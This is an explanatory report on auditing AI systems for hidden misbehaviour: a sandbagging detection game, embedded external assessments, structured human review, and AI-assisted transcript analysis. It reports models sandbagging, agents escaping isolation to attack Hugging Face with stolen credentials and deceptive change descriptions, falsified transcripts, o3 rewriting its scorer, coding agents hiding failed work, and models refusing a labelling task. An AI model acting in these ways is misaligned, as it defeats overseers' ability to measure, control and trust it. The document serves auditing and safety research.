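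The audit found plenty of odd behaviour in the harmless models. The red team had given two of them habits that did not affect their scores. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Oak, which was sandbagging, had the same habits as Baobab, so those habits did not distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones.

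One AI tool wrongly reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab's answers to difficult science questions, when Baobab was not hiding any ability. The tool cited real errors (a calculation in which 33.9 − 105.7 came to 33.9, and some garbled words) and an overall score of 49.9%, which it treated as suspiciously close to half.

Expectations affected the verdict on Yew even more clearly. Yew was a copy of the model the team knew to be harmless, padded with layers that did nothing to make it appear larger. The team found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of that size to do better. They ended up 95% sure it was sandbagging.

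Most of the accusations in the first phase came from a different method. The team repeated the tests with different instructions, including some that should not have helped, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in a model's score. They thought an unusual instruction might bring out an ability that the model was hiding. But the scores of harmless models jumped too, and each model responded to different instructions, so the team could not use the known harmless model as a baseline for normal jumps. The team also had too many combinations of model, test and instruction to repeat each one often enough to rule out chance.

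### Why evidence from internals was hard to trust

The blue team also used linear probes, which calculate a score from a model's internal activity:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the model's activity values while it processes a piece of text. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to examples with known answers. The team fitted its probes to statements that a model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. A high score on a test was then supposed to indicate deception.

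These scores were clearly raised for Cedar on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. The probes therefore picked out the model whose transcripts looked innocent. The team still gave Cedar a credence of only 25% because it was unsure what the probes measured.

The team had good reasons for doubt. Baobab's double negatives and repeated options also raised the scores, and the team could not separate this effect from signs of deception. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set. The team rightly ignored Oak's probe because it failed a basic check. Its score did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform.

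A score also doesn't show what produced it. After the game, the researchers concluded that examining more closely which words raised the scores could have made the team more confident in some of the probes, but they doubted it would have provided indisputable evidence.

Labels for internal units might not have solved the problem either. The researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to the two sandbagging models and found some units with suspicious labels, such as ones about programming errors or hedging. But in the original model, which nobody had trained to sandbag, the most active unit during the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken this as evidence of sandbagging. The researchers themselves disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

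### What changed when the team could train the models

In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores rose. One example teaches a model very little, so a large rise suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, so the team raised its credence from 25% to 96%.

Harmless models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained ten percentage points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The model the team knew to be harmless gained as much on part of the reasoning test, which made them less confident in the method.

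The team then ran out of time before training Yew, or training any model on the security exercise, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers trained Oak on that exercise after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. They think the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew if it had run these experiments. That could have brought the result to four of five, but the right experiments are easier to choose once you know which models are sandbagging.

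### How much can five models show?

Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. The blue team's results are therefore compatible with guessing, and also with some skill. If the final's models were a random sample of similar ones, two correct answers out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85% for the team's success rate.

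In each phase, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models. It raised false alarms on all three harmless models in the first phase and on two of them in the second. A team with a false-alarm rate of 50% would still flag all three one time in eight. The two phases used the same models, so they are not independent trials.

The number of correct answers is a poor measure of an audit, because an auditor who read nothing and called every model harmless would have scored three out of five while approving both sandbagging models.

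The game is better evidence of what can go wrong under hard conditions than of how audits usually go. The red team chose both the models and the tests to defeat the blue team, whereas most real models do not come from someone trying to fool an auditor. In the practice game, the same approach gave four correct answers out of five in a quarter of the time, so the difficulty of the models seems to have mattered more than the number of hours.

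Taylor and colleagues caution that their results come from one blue team and ten models across both games, and that both sandbagging models in the final came from the same original model. All the tests had clear right answers, and they expect that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work. Some of the harmless models may also have been performing below their potential for ordinary reasons, which would have made them look like they were sandbagging when they improved, a problem real auditors would also face.

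They advise removing sandbagging without first trying to detect it. Training on a single correct example restored every sandbagging model's hidden performance on the task in question. If a test is meant to find out what a model can do, it matters little if the training also improves a harmless model. But this method requires permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on, and a model that came to sandbag by itself might resist the training.

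### How much time and access do outside auditors get?

Outside auditors have often had less time with a model than the blue team did. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the tests for deception and sabotage that the organisation has run for AI developers. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

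The organisation declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But in September 2025 it had reported evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sandbagging. So outside testers can sometimes find natural sandbagging, although we can't tell from what they found how much they missed.

A model that behaves differently for auditors is a problem even if they have plenty of time. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't.

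Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which an outsider cannot check by sending prompts.

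For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to companies' most capable internal models, including the full text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

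### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

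| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
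| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

If all six people from Apollo Research worked full time, they would have about 3,800 person-hours, 16 times as many as the blue team had in the final game. Their task is also much broader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

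#### What the assessors may see

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' full reasoning. They may also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

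OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI provides computing power and a workspace but does not pay Transluce for the assessment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics have focused on the assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

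Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. But he also warned that auditors who share an office and social life with employees find it harder to criticise them.

#### What they may publish

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could report a serious fault in one of these models to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but not to the public.

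Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes similar terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing but could not judge it themselves.

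Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work for OpenAI than to an independent assessment.

#### Findings so far

The programme is at an early stage, and Apollo Research and Transluce have not yet published the reports they promised. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed to run another test.

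Apollo Research and OpenAI were already arguing about access in early December. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI said that this mischaracterised the initial access the company had planned, and that discussions were continuing. Apollo had earlier said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

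Chen's reply does not rule out wider access later. If the scope stays as narrow as Meinke describes, the assessors might learn something about whether that part of training encourages subversion, but they could not determine whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, one of the questions they had planned to answer.

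## Which ways of organising the work help people find more faults?

Outside auditors have little say in how much access a company gives them. They have more control over what each person looks at, in what order, and which questions they answer. In several experiments, researchers kept the material the same but changed how people inspected it, and found large differences in how many faults people caught.

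### A structured review of each decision

The US Army devised the after-action review to help teams learn from training exercises. Computer scientists at Oregon State University adapted it for people who inspect AI systems. Their version has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the AI agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what should have happened.
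4. The inspector describes what did happen.
5. The inspector suggests why.
6. The inspector writes down what they learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the inspector draws lessons from all of them.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the review on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and attack each other's bases. The replay stopped at two decisions, and a diagram showed some of the actions the agent had considered, the results it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. The diagrams contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round, although the rules allow only one.

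A coin toss assigned 33 people to the review and 32 to free inspection. Both groups saw the same diagrams. The free group could move around them as they liked. The review group had to finish one row before starting another, and to answer questions about what the agent did, why it did it, and what they would change.

| Average per person | Free inspection | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
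| Share of the ten bugs found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 11.6% | 17.9% |

Sensitivity almost tripled and the reports became more accurate, so the review group was not simply reporting everything. All ten bugs were easier to find with the review. The paper's statement that reviewers were "almost six times as likely" to find a given bug is based on an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference.

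People who used the review still missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. They also spent significantly longer on the task, which may explain part of their advantage. The experiment changed the questions, the order of work and the option to label problems together, so it does not show which of these helped.

Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* says that free exploration gave very uneven results and that the review made people more consistent. In the published experiment, scores varied more in the review group (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points against 10.5), although the spread was smaller relative to the average score. Alan Fern, who led the project, concluded that good tools are "only part of the story".

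### A grid of capabilities and tests

CheckList helps people decide what to test in a language model. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced it, and three of the team had earlier created LIME. It is a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as understanding negation or coping with typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers.
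- An invariance test changes something that should not affect the output, such as the name of a city.
- A directional test makes a change that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make a model rate it as more positive.

Part of the grid for Google's sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, shows these failure rates:

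| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | not tested |
| Negation | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |

For the negation test, the researchers wrote the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and a list of words for each gap. Two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") would already give 12 sentences. All of them should count as negative, so a program can mark the answers. Google's classifier got about three-quarters of the sentences wrong.

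Ribeiro's team then gave 18 people two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people had no guidance, six had a list of capabilities, and six had the list and a tool for making templates.

| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
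| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which is only about a page long. Templates helped participants produce far more inputs, but they found less than one extra bug per person, and that difference is too small to trust with six people in a group. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, though a new rater gave nearly identical totals. Nobody knew how many bugs the model had, so the study does not measure what share of them participants found.

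CheckList also helped people who already tested their model thoroughly. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs they had not known about.

### When a model proposes the tests

Writing tests is slow, and people run out of ideas. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, writes many variations on a few existing tests. AdaTest runs them on the model under inspection and lists the most likely failures first. A person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics, and GPT-3 uses these to write the next batch.

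One user started with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly gave no probability of being positive. After a few rounds, the user had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier gave a 0.94 probability of being positive.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In a separate test, 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political comments that a content filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the comments themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may account for some of the increase, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice would explain at most a 2.5-fold increase.

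Counting failures probably overstates AdaTest's advantage, because the tool looks for variations on failures it has already found. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but five times as many failures could still mean fewer than five times as many distinct faults. Results also depend on who writes the tests. When people wrote comments on behalf of the opposing political side, raters from that side accepted them only half as often.

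*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a later tool that lets users ask for particular tests in plain language and mark answers as "not sure". Six practitioners using it found 0.83 failures per minute, within the original AdaTest's range of 0.6 to 2, though their task was less narrowly defined. The study had no comparison group.

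*Botender* (2025) generates difficult cases for people who write a chatbot's instructions. In a blind comparison, most participants said these cases revealed more to improve than standard ones. *STELLAR* (2026) automates the search for failures and leaves people to sort them into types. An experienced tester judged all the types realistic, and earlier testing had missed two of them.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes similar tests of an in-car assistant that used GPT-5. The assistant sometimes confirmed changes it had not made, and it refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because the word "kill" looked malicious.

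### Test results as an aid to reviewers

Some AI agents improve by rewriting their stored instructions, known as skills. A rewrite that helps with one task can make the agent fail at another. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a skill's past successes and failures into tests and runs them on every rewrite. The paper also reports a study of whether the tests helped people judge if a rewrite had preserved the skill's earlier behaviour.

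Eighteen software-engineering graduate students each judged 60 rewrites, making 1,080 judgments in all. Every student worked under all three conditions in the table, in a balanced order. The right answers came from an independent audit.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy | Median time | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes | 54.8% | 95.2 s | 0.34 |
| The changes and three transcripts | about 67% | 82.7 s | 0.46 |
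| The changes, the tests and their results | 84.6% | 61.4 s | 0.61 |

The middle accuracy is an average of the published rates for harmful and harmless rewrites. Reviewers were also better at judging how likely they were to be right when they had the tests, as the gap between their confidence and their error rate shrank from 19 to 8 percentage points. The paper's separate rates for misses and false alarms are harder to use because they don't add up to 100% with the rates for correct answers.

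The reviewers may have improved mainly by following the test results. On the 600 rewrites from which their items were drawn, the automated system wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones and accepted 11% of the harmful ones. It was right about 90% of the time, more often than the people who saw its tests. The experiment does not show whether the reviewers would have noticed when a test was wrong.

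### Where to look and what to decide

These procedures all direct people's attention. People in the CheckList study tested about three capabilities without guidance and more than seven with the list. The procedures also replace a large judgment, such as whether a model works, with small ones, such as whether one prediction follows the rules of a game, whether one sentence is negative, or whether a rewrite still does one particular thing. Inspectors then have less to remember and are probably less likely to approve something because it looks reasonable overall.

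Critic models, which helped people check summaries by listing possible flaws, work in a similar way. But asking small questions is not enough if the system being inspected supplies the answers, as it did for some of the green ticks in the redesigned interface for web-agent transcripts.

### Does a checklist find only the faults its authors foresaw?

There is good evidence that a checklist draws attention away from anything its writers did not think of. In the original CheckList tests, Microsoft's sentiment classifier failed 4% of the time on clearly positive sentences and never on negated positive ones. AdaTest users later found many failures on the same topics, because the checklist had covered them with too few phrasings. For example, the classifier labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

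AdaTest has the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined topics that AdaTest's creators had tested until failures became hard to find, and found areas where the model still failed. Testers who stop finding new failures may therefore have searched only part of a topic.

The tests that Yi and colleagues generated missed 11% of harmful rewrites in the main audit. In three categories that the researchers had held back, they missed 16%, 34% and 47%, with the highest rate for irreversible actions, such as sending a message before checking it. A wrong test can also prevent a fault from being fixed. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct, the system blocked 31% of the proper fixes. A rule for retiring bad tests reduced this to 8%.

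But a list can also prompt people to think of things that are not on it. The Microsoft team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good", which CheckList's creators had not thought of. The after-action review avoids much of the problem because it lists questions instead of faults. Khanna and colleagues never defined a bug for their participants, and the free group still found fewer bugs than the group using the review.

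The objection is therefore a reason for auditors to leave time for unguided search, but not to give up on structure. Yi and colleagues similarly recommend sampling inputs that the tests do not cover.

### Seeded checks

An auditor can estimate how many faults an inspector misses by planting items with known faults among the ordinary ones. If the inspector reports 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. If the inspector also reports seven genuine faults, the best estimate is that the sample contained ten, three of which the inspector missed. The auditor can estimate false alarms in a similar way by planting harmless items that look suspicious.

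A simpler version is to test people before they start. Yi and colleagues gave 21 candidates a five-question quiz with known answers and excluded the three who failed.

Seeding also makes faults less rare, which may help inspectors stay alert. But the estimated detection rate will be too high if the seeded faults are easier to find than natural ones. Khanna and colleagues' bugs came from the agent itself, but people in pilot sessions rarely found the subtlest ones, so the researchers exaggerated some. The 23% detection rate would probably have been lower otherwise.

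### A second reader

Two people can also read the same items separately. If each has a sensitivity of s and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them reports a fault is

1 − (1 − s)²

If two readers each catch 70% of the faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. Misses are rarely independent, even if the readers never speak, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader catches 95% of the easier half of the faults and 45% of the harder half. Each still averages 70%, but together they catch only about 85%, even if their misses are independent within each half.

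| How the readers' misses overlap | Faults caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 91% |
| Half of the faults are hard for both | 85% |
| Both miss exactly the same faults | 70% |

Adding a second reader also increases false alarms. If two readers each wrongly report 5% of faultless items, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly report 9.75%.

People who search freely may overlap less in what they find. Rastogi and colleagues' six users created 27 topics, and only two overlapped. But all 32 people in Khanna and colleagues' free group missed the same bug. This could be chance. With an average detection rate of 8%, 32 independent readers would all miss a given bug about 7% of the time, and there were ten bugs for which this could happen.

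Two readers are no longer independent if one sees the other's conclusions first. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) found that an AI system's wrong descriptions could mislead people looking for defects in games. When the description was right but the verdict was wrong, people were still correct more often than without help (51.7% against 37.0%). This suggests that a first reader who must pass something on should share observations but not the verdict. A third person can settle disagreements, as happened in Yi and colleagues' audit for 11.7% of the cases that a program could not decide.

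An auditor who can draw as many outputs as they like will find more faults by giving a second reader new outputs than by having both readers check the same ones. In the earlier example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, one reader needed a sample of about 42,800. Two such readers working independently would need a sample of only 32,900, but both would have to read all of it, for a total of 65,800 readings. Double reading makes more sense when the material is limited, as with the transcripts from a single incident.

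## What happens when AI systems do the reading?

Adding a second reader doubles the work, and some records are too long for even one reader to get through. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

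*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that OpenAI let three outsiders carry out. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

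Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimated that the transcripts contained as much text as roughly 10,000 typical novels. If a novel has 90,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes just under 700,000 words per transcript and the investigators say that many ran to millions of tokens. At the same reading speed, three people working six ten-hour days could have read about 0.3% of the text, or four transcripts.

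The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often managed large groups of other agents, searched for patterns and picked out short passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Human readers at $40 an hour would have cost $2.4 million, but the difference in speed mattered more. By the last visit, OpenAI let the team process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 10,000 novels in about three minutes.

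### Mistakes by the AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues write that they "heavily delegated" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent searched all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims failed on closer inspection, though it found some useful examples.

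The investigators also worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. According to Albergotti, a second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board the attacking agents were using to coordinate.

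GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident it was analysing. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal OpenAI model. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of them. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that auditors who treat an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts as untrusted input, but adds that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

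### Checks that people could make

The investigators tried to check the analysis by hand, but many passages made little sense without a lot of context. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of their own. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read them.

One of the most useful checks was a small random sample. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a keyword search. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those 15 to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and could trace 25%. The selection was therefore missing most of the relevant agents, and reading the selected transcripts more carefully could not have revealed this. OpenAI then supplied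 a much larger set. A new sample of 100 messages indicated that the agents in that set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts did not record it. They tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

Both checks had a definite answer that a person could confirm. Checking whether a summary fairly describes an agent's motives is much harder, and the investigators often could not read enough of a transcript to do so. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. But they say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

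Greenblatt half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation". A later benchmark, *How good are slop-vestigators?*, tests how many known findings AI investigators can recover from records of the OpenAI agents' activity. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports covered 29% of the findings when it had ten minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra, however, did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. When the researchers asked Astra for a longer report, its coverage rose by six percentage points, so its shorter reports had probably left out some things it had found.

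OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company's internal use of its own models. *How good are slop-vestigators?* reports the same pattern when the researchers changed the records to make the agents look like Anthropic's, so the cause may be a blind spot that these models share rather than loyalty to OpenAI. If so, agreement between several copies of one model would be poor evidence that they were right.

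### AI auditors on transcripts with known answers

The Hugging Face incident cannot show what share of faults an AI reader finds, because nobody has a complete list of what happened. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides a better test, with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR released it because there was no public collection of realistic transcripts with known misbehaviour, which limited how well anyone could measure the accuracy of AI monitors. Human reviewers labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, and METR tested whether AI auditors could identify the same cases.

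In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with two of METR's original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking.

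Some of these cases were easy to judge. OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would treat every submission as correct. Every AI auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking. Auditors will find it harder to judge a model that does not write down what it is doing, and the newest models can do more without written reasoning.

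The figure for sandbagging is not comparable to the human team's result in the auditing game, though it looks much better. To produce sandbagging for MALT, researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task and then edited the instructions out of its reasoning. In the auditing game, the red team trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it.

The test also treats the human labels as correct. If an AI auditor reports a real fault that the reviewers overlooked, the report counts as a false alarm. If the auditor and the reviewers both miss a fault, the test doesn't count it.

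Hall and Thompson wanted to include two more Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but the researchers kept close to METR's original wording so that they could compare the results. An auditor who relies on an AI reader may therefore have to change the prompt and measure the error rates again when a new version comes out.

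### The false alarms left for people

An AI auditor can catch more faults if it reports transcripts that look only slightly suspicious, but it then raises more false alarms. OpenTools gives Hall and Thompson's estimate as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of the reports would be correct. An auditor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give this ratio if 4% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour.

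In ordinary use, serious misbehaviour can be rarer than that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

The next table shows what would happen if an AI auditor read 100,000 transcripts with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a person needed half an hour to check each report.

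| Base rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Correct reports | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 3,430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 2,550 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 2,500 |

People would need 50,000 hours to read all the transcripts, so the AI auditor saves at least 93% of the work. The remaining work hardly shrinks as faults become rarer, because almost all of it is checking false alarms. In the last row, a reviewer dismisses about 500 false reports for every real fault. People tend to miss rare targets, so the reviewer may well dismiss the real fault too. For half of the reports to be correct at that base rate, the auditor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

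Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable when someone must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is. An auditor can correct for known error rates without checking any single report:

estimated base rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here r is the share of transcripts that the AI auditor reports, f is its false-alarm rate and s is its sensitivity. If it reports 6.86% of the transcripts in the example, the estimate is (0.0686 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 2%.

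The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the same share of reports implies a base rate of 0.9%. To measure a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, people would have to read roughly 1,800 faultless transcripts, which would take about 900 hours at half an hour each. Even that precision would be too low to estimate a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

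Some failures become visible only when an auditor analyses several transcripts together, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. An AI judge that reads transcripts one at a time will miss these failures, however accurate it is on each one, and simply giving a large collection to an AI agent does not scale well. The Hugging Face investigators had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them before they could reconstruct how the agents worked together.

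### AI agents that question a model

An AI system can also carry out the more active part of an audit, which involves writing prompts for a model, reading the answers, deciding what to try next and reporting what appears to be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues built such an investigator agent for AuditBench, their collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. The agent identified a model's hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time when it had the best tool they tested.

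The most effective tools had another AI model write many varied prompts, which gave the agent more of the target's behaviour to examine. Tools for examining internal activity sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's results. The agent sometimes made little use of a tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or collected the right evidence and still failed to form the right hypothesis. Human experts had this last problem in the sandbagging game, when they thought Cedar was probably harmless even though their probes had singled it out.

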